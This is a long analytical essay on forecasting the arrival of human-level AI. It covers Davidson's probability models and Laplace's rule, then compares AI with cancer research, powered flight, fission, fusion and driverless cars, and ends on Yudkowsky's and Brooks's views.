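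One of the four methods behind the 15% treats amounts of computation like the drawers in the desk problem. Davidson took 10<sup>21</sup> operations as the least that AGI might need, roughly enough to run a program as demanding as a human brain for two weeks. He set the upper end at 10<sup>41</sup>, an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. He spread 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between them, 4% each, and left 20% for larger amounts.

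By 2020 the largest training run had passed about 2.7 of the twenty factors of ten without producing AGI, so the chance for each remaining factor had risen from 4% to about 4.5%. In the cautious case, cheaper computing and higher spending would cover another 3.3 factors by 2036, which gives a 15% chance of AGI by then. The aggressive case gives 29%. As with the calendar window, the chance rises with each failure because the calculation assumes an end point. Here there is at least an argument for the end point, that engineers shouldn't need more computation than evolution did, although Shulman and Bostrom's point about luck weakens that argument.

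Davidson's overall forecast combines the three kinds of trial. He gave each an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes' rule, which lowered the weight of models under which success was likely before 2021. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With inputs he considered extreme, the figure for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

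He also calculated that the forecast would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. The lower figure is now the relevant one for anyone who accepts his inputs and his definition. The fall partly reflects the fewer years left before 2036, so it doesn't mean that five more years of failure made AGI look much harder. In the simple calendar version with f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9% over the same five years, while the yearly chance falls only from 1/364 to 1/369.

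### The objection that the chance is not constant

The most obvious objection is that the chance of success can't have been the same every year. In Davidson's basic model, AGI is more likely to arrive in 1956 than in any later year, because the estimate is highest before the first failure. But nobody could have built AGI with the computers of 1956, and later researchers had earlier work to build on.

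Davidson replies with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown yearly chance. The chance of finishing all of them in a given year is tiny at first, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. For comparison, he set this model and the basic one to give the same chance of success within the first hundred years. With two achievements, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. The forecast rises because the model moves probability from the early decades, which have already passed, to later ones. He found similar results when the steps had to come in order. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the basic and step-by-step models differed by less than a factor of two.

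The reply works only if nobody knows how many steps remain. Davidson's models account for AGI being unfinished, but they allow that only one step could be left. To show how much knowing the number of steps would matter, he gives each achievement Laplace's generous 50% chance in its first year. If one achievement is still missing after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. It falls to 4% if two are missing and 0.8% if three are.

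Someone who can show that three independent breakthroughs are still missing has a strong case that human-level AI is not near. That case rests mostly on the missing breakthroughs, and the number of years without success would not be enough to make it alone.

A related objection is that the model counts a year in which AI systems improve enormously as the same kind of failure as a year in which they don't improve at all. Davidson left out evidence of progress on purpose, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He accepts that for some people this evidence is the most important. His figures are therefore poor forecasts for anyone who knows what current systems can do, though they still show how much can be inferred from the passing years alone.

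### The objection that there is no clear first trial

Critics can also ask why the count begins in 1956 and why a trial lasts a year. The starting date matters less than one might expect. If the count begins in 2000, when by Davidson's estimate computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 4.8% with f = 1/300 and from 8.9% to 12% with f = 1/100.

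Starting the count much earlier dramatically lowers the chance of human-level AI only if every year counts equally. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, and counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure cuts the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. But a year of the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year of the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then around 3%.

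Moving the start date earlier can have the same effect as lowering the first-trial probability. In the version with one virtual success, a person who starts at 1/10 and sees ten failures ends up with the same beliefs as someone who starts at 1/20 and has seen none. Someone who thinks serious attempts began before 1956 can therefore keep that date and lower the first-trial probability instead.

A bigger problem for Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on the length of a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. The first treats the decade as one failed trial and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. The second counts ten failed years and gets 10/21, or about 48%, for the same decade. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

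The two seismologists disagree because applying the rule to different units of time gives them different priors. Before seeing any data, the first put the chance of an earthquake in the first decade at 50%, and the second put it at 91%. Applying the same rule to AI in months would have given a 99% chance of success by the end of 1965.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by letting the trials become infinitely short. After a time T without success, the chance of no success in a further time t is:

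1/(1 + t/T)

For AI, with T = 70 years and t = 10, the chance of continued failure is 87.5%, which leaves a 12.5% chance of success by the end of 2035. Laplace's yearly rule gives almost the same chance of success, 12%. After seventy years without success, the size of the time unit hardly affects the forecast, although it greatly changes what the rule implies about the 1950s.

The formula also gives a 50% chance that success will come within a further period as long as the wait so far, so human-level AI would have even odds of arriving by 2095. Davidson distrusts this reasoning and gives the example of someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for another month, when most buildings last much longer. Sevilla and Erdil agree that their rule works poorly when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. They consider Davidson's approach a solid choice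 where suitable reference classes exist, though they would like a better argument for his number of virtual successes.

Davidson avoids the problem of units by choosing f to match a probability of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years. Someone who counts in months then uses a smaller f than someone who counts in years, and their forecasts agree. This solves the mathematical problem, but people have to agree on the 10%.

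### What the failed years can settle

In all these models, repeated failure rules out the fastest timelines first. A hypothesis that gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by now loses far more support than one that gave it 10%. Davidson concludes that the failures are mainly a reason to doubt very short timelines. A very low forecast has to come from the starting assumptions. With f = 1/1000, the chance of success within sixteen years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64.

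Likewise, the record should make "human-level AI will never come" seem much more likely only to people who had expected quick success. The constant-chance models assume that success will come eventually if research goes on forever, so "never" has to be added as a separate possibility. Suppose someone gave it 20% in 1956. If their prior for the other 80% was f = 1/300, seventy years of failure raise "never" only to about 24%. If they used Laplace's rule instead, "never" rises to about 95%, because that rule gave only a 1 in 71 chance of seventy years without success.

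The models also all imply that failure alone can't make a predicted date earlier. Each year without success rules out the earliest dates in a forecast and leaves the later ones, so the median moves later or stays where it is. Each failed year moves it half a year later with the hundred-year window, and one year later if the yearly chance is constant and known, as in the joke that AI is always twenty years away. In Davidson's simple version it moves two years later, because each failure also lowers the estimated yearly chance. But in AI Impacts' surveys since 2016, the 50% date has moved earlier. If that reflects real changes of opinion, the researchers surveyed must have been responding to something other than the lack of success, such as what new systems could do.

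The prior mostly determines whether the chance of human-level AI in the coming year has risen or fallen since 1956, and how large it is now. Someone who began with the hundred-year window now gives human-level AI an 18% chance of arriving in the next ten years, while someone who began with f = 1/1000 gives it 0.9%. Seventy years of failure had a probability of 44% on the first view and 93% on the second, so the record since 1956 favours the second by only about two to one. Ten more years of failure would multiply that ratio by just 1.2. The arrival of human-level AI in that time would favour the first view by about twenty to one.

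## The comparison with cancer research

Seventy years without human-level AI have not moved forecasters far from their starting assumptions, so some look for guidance to other long research efforts, such as cancer research. Campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, and the head of the National Cancer Institute later aimed to end deaths from cancer by 2015. Neither goal was met, and cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States. But doctors can now cure several cancers, and the American cancer death rate is more than a quarter lower than in 1971.

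### Who hoped for a cure by 1976

People hoped for a general cure for cancer even before the campaign that set a date for one. Kenneth Endicott, the first director of a federal program that tested thousands of chemicals as cancer drugs in the 1950s, predicted that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*.

The 1976 date came from the circle of Mary Lasker, a wealthy philanthropist who had long lobbied for medical research. On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group she had helped to form, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, as believing that "we are so close to a cure for cancer", and included the question "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

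Congress then adopted the date. According to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the campaign, Senator Ralph Yarborough proposed in March 1970 that a panel of experts recommend how to cure the major cancers by 1976. Researchers had told him years earlier that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure within a decade. Later in 1970, both houses unanimously passed a resolution that called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig notes that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society or the new panel called this "preposterous", and that scientists in general kept quiet too.

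President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, and writers often attribute a deadline for a cure to him. According to the History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021), he promised $1.6 billion over three years and a cure by the bicentennial. John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Sorry, But So Far War on Cancer Has Been a Bust* (2014), repeats a claim that Nixon vowed to cure the disease within five years.

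Nixon's statements about the legislation were more careful. His *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), issued in May, warned of "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". His *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, issued when he signed it, called biomedical research uncertain and said its rate of progress "cannot be predicted with confidence". At the signing ceremony he said he did not want to raise false hopes, according to a transcript from MSK, a New York cancer center. None of the three statements gives a date for a cure. Nixon may have been less careful elsewhere, but the five-year promise doesn't fit what he said on these occasions.

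The 1976 date was therefore more a campaign slogan and a goal of Congress than a forecast. Asking "why don't we try" in an advertisement is a much weaker commitment than Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human job by 1980. Some of the researchers closest to the campaign also had doubts. James Holland, who treated childhood leukemia and sat on the Senate's panel, recalls in a Retro Report documentary that he told Lasker the country needed more basic science. He says she "almost exploded" and replied that people needed medicine.

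### The goal for 2015

The second date came from Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute. In February 2003 he told his advisory board that his goal was "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015", as The Cancer Letter reported in *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003). In a later speech at the UC Davis Cancer Center, he said he was not promising a "cure". His goal allowed for patients who still had cancer but no longer died of it.

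Von Eschenbach's goal was closer to a forecast than the campaigners' had been. When board members questioned him in June 2003, he denied that it was "an unrealistic expectation", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). The Wilson Center's *Confronting Cancer Now* (2003) reports his view that the exponential growth of scientific knowledge and new technologies such as genomics could make the goal possible. Two years later Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal five years sooner, as von Eschenbach recounts in *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*.

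Even if knowledge about cancer grew exponentially, deaths did not fall at a matching rate. The American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026) projects that cancer will kill 626,140 Americans in 2026. Researchers can identify the mutations in a tumour long before anyone has a drug that stops it growing.

### What happened to the death rate

The usual measure of progress against cancer is the age-adjusted death rate, the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people, corrected for changes in the population's age. Without the correction, the rate would rise in an ageing country even if the risk at every age stayed the same.

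John Bailar and Heather Gornik calculated in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997) that the death rate rose for twenty years after the Act, from 189.6 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, and had fallen only to 200.9 by 1994. They concluded that the effect of new treatments on mortality had been "largely disappointing" and called for more research on prevention. Bailar had judged decades of work on treatment "a qualified failure" in 1986, and he and Gornik saw little reason to change that verdict, despite real gains for children and for patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system.

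They also correctly predicted that the small decline since 1991 would continue, mainly because people were smoking less. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010) found in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* that by 2006 the death rate was 11% below its 1970 level for men and 6% below it for women. A later study led by Tyler Kratzer, summarized in the American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021), found that the rate in 2019 was 27% below its 1971 level and 32% below its 1991 level. By 2023 it was 34% below its 1991 peak, or roughly 29% below its 1971 level. The Society estimates that the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths.

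The number of deaths, however, rose. In *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, a briefing for Congress, McKenzie (1971) gave an estimate of 335,000 deaths for 1971, and the number expected for 2026 is nearly twice that. The population has grown and aged, and older people are more likely to get cancer. The death rate better measures what research and prevention have achieved, but the number of deaths shows how far the country remains from the 2015 goal.

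### Smoking, screening and treatment

The causes of the decline are easier to separate for individual cancers than for all cancers combined. The table combines findings from Kratzer's study with those of Bailar and Gornik, whose data end in the mid-1990s.

| Cancer | Death rate | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, mouth, bladder | Large declines | Less smoking |
| Cervix | Down by as much as 70% since 1971 | Fewer cases, and smear tests that find growths before they become cancer |
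| Stomach | Down by as much as 70% since 1971 | Fewer cases, for reasons not well understood |
| Breast (women), colon and rectum | Large declines | Screening and better treatment |
| Childhood cancers | Down by about half between the 1970s and the mid-1990s | Better treatment |
| Brain, oesophagus | Limited progress | |
| Pancreas | Up since 1971 | |

Much of the improvement had little to do with a cure. Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, says in Retro Report's film that the Act may have done less to reduce deaths than the Surgeon General's 1964 announcement that smoking causes lung cancer. Before the Act became law, McKenzie's briefing had already named cigarettes as the main cause of lung cancer, and the Senate's panel had estimated that ending smoking would prevent 15% of all cancer deaths.

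Childhood leukemia had been the campaign's best argument. Doctors had started to cure it in the 1960s, and Lasker argued that other cancers could follow. By the mid-1990s treatment had halved the death rates for the main childhood cancers, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993. Lasker had committed the first-step fallacy, as some AI researchers did.

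Treatment has achieved more since Bailar and Gornik wrote. According to the American Cancer Society, five-year survival for myeloma, a blood cancer, has risen from 32% in the mid-1990s to 62%. For cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body, it has risen from 17% to 35%. The Society now lists better treatment, along with less smoking and earlier detection, as a main cause of the decline in deaths. Although the pessimists of 1997 were right about the previous 25 years, they were probably too gloomy about what would follow over the next 25.

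The fall in the cancer death rate overstates progress toward the cure that people promised. A smoker who quits and never gets lung cancer lowers the death rate without bringing a cure any closer. Human-level AI has no obvious counterpart to quitting smoking, so the fairest comparison is with treatment alone, which has improved more slowly and less evenly.

### Problems that show their size gradually

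Steve Newman, a software engineer, uses cancer research to explain how AI can improve quickly and still be far from human level. He wrote *The AI Progress Paradox* for Second Thoughts in 2023, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, speculated that human-level AI could arrive in two or three years. Newman expected it to take decades.

Newman argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. His main example is driverless cars. With cancer, researchers first needed drugs that attacked cancer cells. Then they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another. They also had to spare healthy tissue, get drugs into the middle of solid tumours and stop tumours from mutating to escape a drug. He thinks today's treatments would seem miraculous to a researcher from the 1970s, yet each advance exposed more of the problem.

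He sees the same pattern in AI. He thinks that a few years before the language model GPT-4 came out, almost anyone would have said that a top score on a college-level biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 got a top score with shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge, so the exam was a poor test of general intelligence. On this view, critics who demand a harder test each time a program passes one aren't necessarily acting in bad faith, because they may have learned that the old test measured less than everyone thought.

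A team can make real progress while its expected finish date keeps moving back. Suppose it must solve 100 known problems to finish a job and solves ten a year, so it predicts that it will finish in ten years. But every year it also discovers eight new problems. After five years it has solved 50 and has 90 left, so it now predicts that it will finish in year 14. At this rate, it will finish in year 50. If it discovered ten new problems a year, it would always have 100 left and would always predict that it was ten years from finishing.

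After five years the first team has 90 problems left and the second has 100, although one will eventually finish and the other never will. In both cases, an observer would see missed dates and a long list of solved problems. Newman's account is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks missed dates prove a lack of progress, but it can't show that a late goal will ever be reached.

The history of cancer research can't show whether human-level AI will ever arrive either, since there is still no general cure. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future's War on Cancer* (2011) quotes the cancer researcher Michael Shimkin, who called cancer "a solvable problem" in a 1973 book without saying when anyone would solve it. He may be right, but the decades since have not settled the question.

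Newman's account also doesn't fully explain why the hopes of 1969 failed, because part of the problem's size was already visible. He writes as if researchers learned along the way that cancer is many diseases, but the Citizens Committee's advertisement already said that there were about 200 types of cancer and that drugs could cure four of them. McKenzie reported that the share of patients who survived had risen from one in five in 1930 to one in three. At that pace, it would have taken about another two hundred years for every patient to survive. This calculation is crude, but anyone in Congress could have looked up the figures, and they gave no reason to expect a cure within six years.

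The campaigners had a reason to hope for a shortcut. Uncontrolled growth is common to all cancers, and almost 100 viruses were known to cause cancer in animals, which suggested that many cancers might have a similar cause. The campaigners bet on this before anyone had shown it was true. Early AI researchers similarly hoped that the principles behind good chess would apply to thought in general.

If AI were following the pattern of cancer research, forecasters should keep discovering new obstacles and moving their dates later. In AI Impacts' surveys, the 50% date for machines that can do every task instead moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Newman would probably answer that impressive results mislead people. He warns that estimates extrapolated from what AI can already do are always likely to be too optimistic, and he thought the tests AI had passed by 2023 were too similar to count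 as separate achievements. He compares them to tennis's four major tournaments, since winning all four doesn't make people wonder about a player's chances in the Tour de France. The tests required no background knowledge of a particular job, and a qualified person could complete each part in a few minutes.

This may be correct, but it is a claim about the models of 2023 and needs rechecking for each new generation. "Always" is also too strong. A forecaster who knows that hidden problems are likely can allow for them, and some tasks turn out easier than expected. Newman himself warns that particular tasks may be solved unexpectedly soon because they don't require general intelligence.

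### Whether human-level AI splits up as "cure" did

Doctors no longer expect a single cure for cancer. One researcher in Retro Report's film calls it "many hundreds of diseases", and *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* (2013) found that medicine still lacked a broadly applicable way to treat many of the most common types. The answer to when cancer will be cured therefore depends on the type of cancer. Science's *Cancer Research and The $90 Billion Metaphor* (2011) reported that around 80% of children with the most common childhood leukemia survived, while an average patient with advanced pancreatic cancer lived six months.

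Human-level AI can also be divided, to some extent, into separate tasks. Computers won at chess in 1997 and later learned to translate and to pass professional exams, so the question of when machines will match people could have a different answer for each task. If a definition requires machines to do every task, the date depends on the hardest one, just as a promise to cure all cancers depends on those that respond worst to treatment. This may be one reason such definitions produce late forecasts.

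But the parts of human-level AI may be more closely connected than the parts of a cancer cure. A human brain can learn chess, law and biology, so a single system can do many kinds of intellectual work, while no known treatment cures every cancer. A single language model can also summarize a document, write code and pass the bar exam, though Newman would count those as one achievement because all three were short tasks without much context. Even so, one improvement to a model can raise its performance on many tasks, whereas a better drug for leukemia may do nothing for a tumour in the pancreas.

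If that difference persists, the remaining parts of human-level AI could arrive closer together than cures for the remaining cancers, and the slow progress against cancer, one type at a time, would be a poor guide to the speed of AI. The comparison would fit better if improvements in the general method didn't help with some skill, such as learning a job over several years.

### Slow trials and fast programs

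Cancer researchers often wait years to find out whether an idea works. Many women with breast cancer received bone marrow transplants, a highly toxic treatment that killed some of them. Fran Visco, who heads a coalition of breast cancer groups, says in Retro Report's film that it took more than ten years to learn that the transplants were no better than ordinary chemotherapy. Prevention is slow too. The national cancer death rate peaked 27 years after the Surgeon General's warning about smoking.

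A programmer can often find the next problem the same day they fix the last one. Newman mentions the familiar experience of being "one more compile" away from finishing a project and then discovering another bug. Training a large AI model may take months, but researchers can start testing it as soon as it is ready, and a failed test doesn't harm a patient.

The history of cancer research is therefore a better guide to how many surprises to expect in AI research than to how many years it will take. If ten hidden obstacles remain, the work will take a century if each takes ten years to find and overcome, but only a decade if each takes one year. People who use cancer research to predict long delays for AI need to say how many obstacles they expect and how long each will take.

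Fast testing has limits. Some human work, such as running a company or improving a school, takes years to judge, and testing whether a machine does it as well as people may take about as long. Quick feedback also doesn't guarantee quick progress. AI research has had quick feedback since the 1950s, and Newell, Shaw and Simon could see by 1960 that their chess program was weak, but it took another 37 years for a computer to beat the world champion.

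### Death rates and test scores

Bailar and Gornik preferred the death rate to other measures because deaths are reliably reported and matter most to the public. The number of new cases depends on how hard doctors look for them. After a blood test for prostate cancer came into wide use, the reported rate of new cases doubled, from 65.6 per 100,000 men in 1974 to 131.8 in 1990, with no visible effect on mortality.

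Survival figures can mislead in a similar way. If a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do, and they find it at 67, he lives three years after the diagnosis. If they find it at 63, he lives seven years and counts as a five-year survivor, although he dies at the same age. Horgan uses this argument against claims of progress. The Society's 2026 milestone, a five-year survival rate of 70% for all cancers combined, is good news only to the extent that patients are living longer, not just being diagnosed earlier. The steep fall in the death rate suggests that many are living longer.

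Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, are more like survival rates than death rates. A score can rise because a system has become more capable, or because the test needed less ability than people assumed, as with GPT-4 and the biology exam. The amount of human work that machines have taken over would be a closer equivalent of the death rate, but it may lag far behind what machines can do, as the surveys' much later dates for full automation suggest.

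The cancer death rate lagged well behind the decline in smoking. Smoking had been falling for years when Bailar told the public in 1986 that the country was losing the war against cancer, but the death rate did not peak until 1991. Someone who trusted only the death rate, the most reliable measure, would have missed a change that was already under way. Someone who waits for AI to show up in employment figures before believing in progress could make the same mistake, while someone who relies on test scores could overestimate progress.

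### How a sceptic can use the same history

A sceptic can accept all the progress against cancer and still use the history of cancer research to argue for long AI timelines. In 1971 the field had political support, a few real cures, fast-growing knowledge and leading experts who thought success was close. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget grew from $227 million to about $6 billion over the next fifty years. None of this produced a general cure, and official hopes have become more modest. *The Impact of Implementing Indicators of Quality of Oncological Care* gives the target of the government's Cancer Moonshot program as a 50% reduction in mortality by 2047.

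People who expect human-level AI soon often point to rising investment, striking results and confident experts. Cancer research shows that all of these signs can be present more than fifty years before success. This supports the view that human-level AI is not near, but not the view that it will never come. The argument rests on those signs rather than on missed dates, so it would be just as strong if nobody had ever mentioned 1976.

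The argument's weakness is that it relies on one case. The cancer campaigners had precedents of their own, and Nixon asked Congress for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". The United States made the moon landing a national goal in 1961 and achieved it in 1969, with the same combination of money, political support and confident experts as the cancer campaign. But the moon landing's engineers already knew the physics of the flight, while scientists in 1971 did not know why cancer cells grow out of control.

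On that point, AI falls somewhere between the moon landing and cancer research. It resembles cancer research because nobody has an accepted theory of intelligence that lists what is still missing. But engineers have built steadily more capable systems without one, and they can test each attempt far sooner than a doctor can test a drug. A sceptic who compares AI to cancer research rather than the moon landing has to defend the choice with facts like these. The failure of past hopes for cancer research isn't enough to justify the comparison, because the comparison is supposed to predict whether today's hopes for AI will also fail.

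## What flight, fission, fusion and driverless cars can show

Cancer research is only one possible precedent, and people who disagree about AI tend to choose different ones. Writers who think experts overestimate how long AI will take often cite the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction. Fusion power and driverless cars are the usual examples of technologies that came late or have not yet arrived.

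### Powered flight

In 1847 a French author, M. de Marles, wrote that "the fruitlessness of a thousand attempts" to build flying machines had shown that no machine could lift itself under its own power. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection of such statements with their dates, has many from the decades that followed.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Time until the Wright brothers' powered flight |
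|---|---|---|
| De Marles, 1847 | A thousand failures prove it impossible | 56 years |
| Joseph Le Conte, naturalist, 1888 | A true flying machine is physically impossible | 15 years |
| Thomas Edison, inventor, 1895 | The aeroplane's possibilities are exhausted | 8 years |
| Simon Newcomb, astronomer, 1901 | Carrying even one man requires a new metal or a new force | 2 years |
| H. G. Wells, novelist, 1901 | A successful aeroplane "very probably before 1950" | 2 years |
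| *New York Times* editorial, 9 October 1903 | One million to ten million years | 69 days |

Le Conte argued that a machine of 300 pounds or more could not fly, because no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds and no engine would ever match an animal's body. He was wrong about engines. When *The Engineer*, a New York magazine, discussed his argument in 1890, its writer thought a trial of a flying machine might be close. The editors added that people had been saying "the day is at hand" for at least a century. They were right about the century of disappointment, but the aeroplane arrived thirteen years later.

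The most quoted forecast came from Wilbur Wright, one of the airplane's inventors. In a 1908 speech in Paris, he said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The remark survives only in recollections, which differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly some day but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. Wilbur's two versions roughly agree, since he was 34 in 1901.

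He made the forecast after a bad season. The brothers' new glider had set a distance record but produced too little lift, and they suspected that the published figures they had used to design it were wrong. By December 1902, a year before the flight, he no longer thought it was decades away. He was planning a larger machine for the following year and wrote that, if all went well, the next step would be a motor.

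Wilbur told his Paris audience that the mistake had put him off predicting for good. But ten months earlier, in January 1908, he had stood by a forecast in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted that two years before, French aviators had promised to surpass the brothers within three months and had failed. That same January, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the Channel. Wilbur could still have argued that his rivals' work wasn't independent of his own.

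### Fission

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called useful nuclear energy "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was referring to the means and knowledge of the day, so he was describing what was possible in 1933 more than forecasting. That September, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei.

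Such a reaction keeps going only if each split leads, on average, to at least one more. If the average is 0.9, a thousand splits lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out, while at 1.1 they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and it grows. When physicists learned around the start of 1939 that uranium nuclei split, nobody had measured how many neutrons each split released.

Enrico Fermi, the leading expert, was doubtful. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about Szilard's idea, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts Rabi's objection that 10% was not remote. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming that one would work.

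However, Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi at Columbia University, recalls on an American Institute of Physics history site that Fermi thought some extra neutrons quite likely and immediately designed an experiment to look for them. Fermi may have expected some neutrons, but too few to sustain a chain reaction. The Office of Nuclear Energy (2017), part of the US Department of Energy, says Fermi directed the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction at a Chicago football stadium on 2 December 1942.

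Fission therefore surprised an expert, but it did not involve a long period of failure, because the working reactor came less than four years after Fermi expressed his doubts. He also gave no date with his 10% estimate, and a single success does not show that the estimate was wrong.

### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. People joke that it is always thirty years away, much as they joke that AI is always twenty years away. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but they had not done so by 1975. An American plan of 1976 gave dates that depended on funding, with a demonstration reactor running by about 1990 at the highest level of spending. The government never provided that money, so the plan's forecasts were not tested when its dates passed.

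Some forecasters expected the delay in fusion power. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by Muehlhauser, mentions an old forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That forecast was right, but few people collect forecasts that something will not happen.

Fusion research has made progress. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times the output. In 2024 the managers of ITER, an international test reactor under construction in France, moved the start of its research from 2025 to 2034.

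No commercial fusion plant is operating in 2026. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity starting in 2028, so another target date for fusion power will soon arrive.

### Driverless cars

In 2007 several cars drove themselves around a mock town in a DARPA competition. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy would arrive within about a year. In 2016, for example, he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen.

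Some AI researchers gave median dates for human-level AI that have since passed, but Musk's missed forecasts of driverless cars count more heavily against him than those dates do against the researchers. The researchers' medians all concern one event, while each of Musk's promises was a new claim about the next twelve months, made when he knew that the last had failed.

Even so, his record was a poor guide to how the technology would progress. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a paid driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. By early 2026 it was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a few American metropolitan areas. Its cars operate only in areas the company has mapped and approved, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck.

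In Second Thoughts, Newman describes problems whose size becomes clear only gradually, which helps explain the delay in driverless cars. A car must be able to stay in its lane before it can encounter windblown rubbish, and it must drive many miles before it encounters a fire crew. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A car from Waymo's rival Cruise drove into wet concrete.

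Newman wrote in 2023 that driverless cars were still not ready, although Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles without a driver. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, while Waymo expanded. Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on the definition. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

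### Yudkowsky on inventors who did not see it coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that major technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people who are about to build them. He cites Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away and Fermi's 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. He believes Fermi also said "fifty years" in 1940, but says he has lost the source.

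Yudkowsky thinks people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, which feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. He does not claim that the phrase means the solution is near, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was. In Bayesian terms, such a forecast has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence either way.

He adds that an invention arrives when the best-informed team is ready, so an average researcher's ignorance is weak evidence of the date. Tools also improve, and he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

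At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's long forecasts did not come from any model of progress. That may be too harsh, because someone can be sure that a cathedral will take decades to build without knowing which part the builders will finish next.

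Yudkowsky's own cases are also weaker evidence than he suggests that nobody can see an invention coming. Wilbur Wright was planning for a motor a year ahead, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi knew how to build the reactor three months before it ran. Outsiders were the most likely to be surprised. This would be a reason to listen to AI researchers inside the leading companies, though they also have an interest in sounding close to success.

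Flight and fission show that an expert can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens. Suppose experts say that 100 inventions are fifty years away, and five of them arrive within five years. Flight and fission could both be among those five even if the experts were right that the other 95 were not close.

### Brooks on wings and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks uses flight to argue that the wait for human-level AI will be long. He compares the products of AI research from 1956 onward to hot air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Around 2010, in his analogy, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) supplied an engine light enough for powered flight. He expects deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes did.

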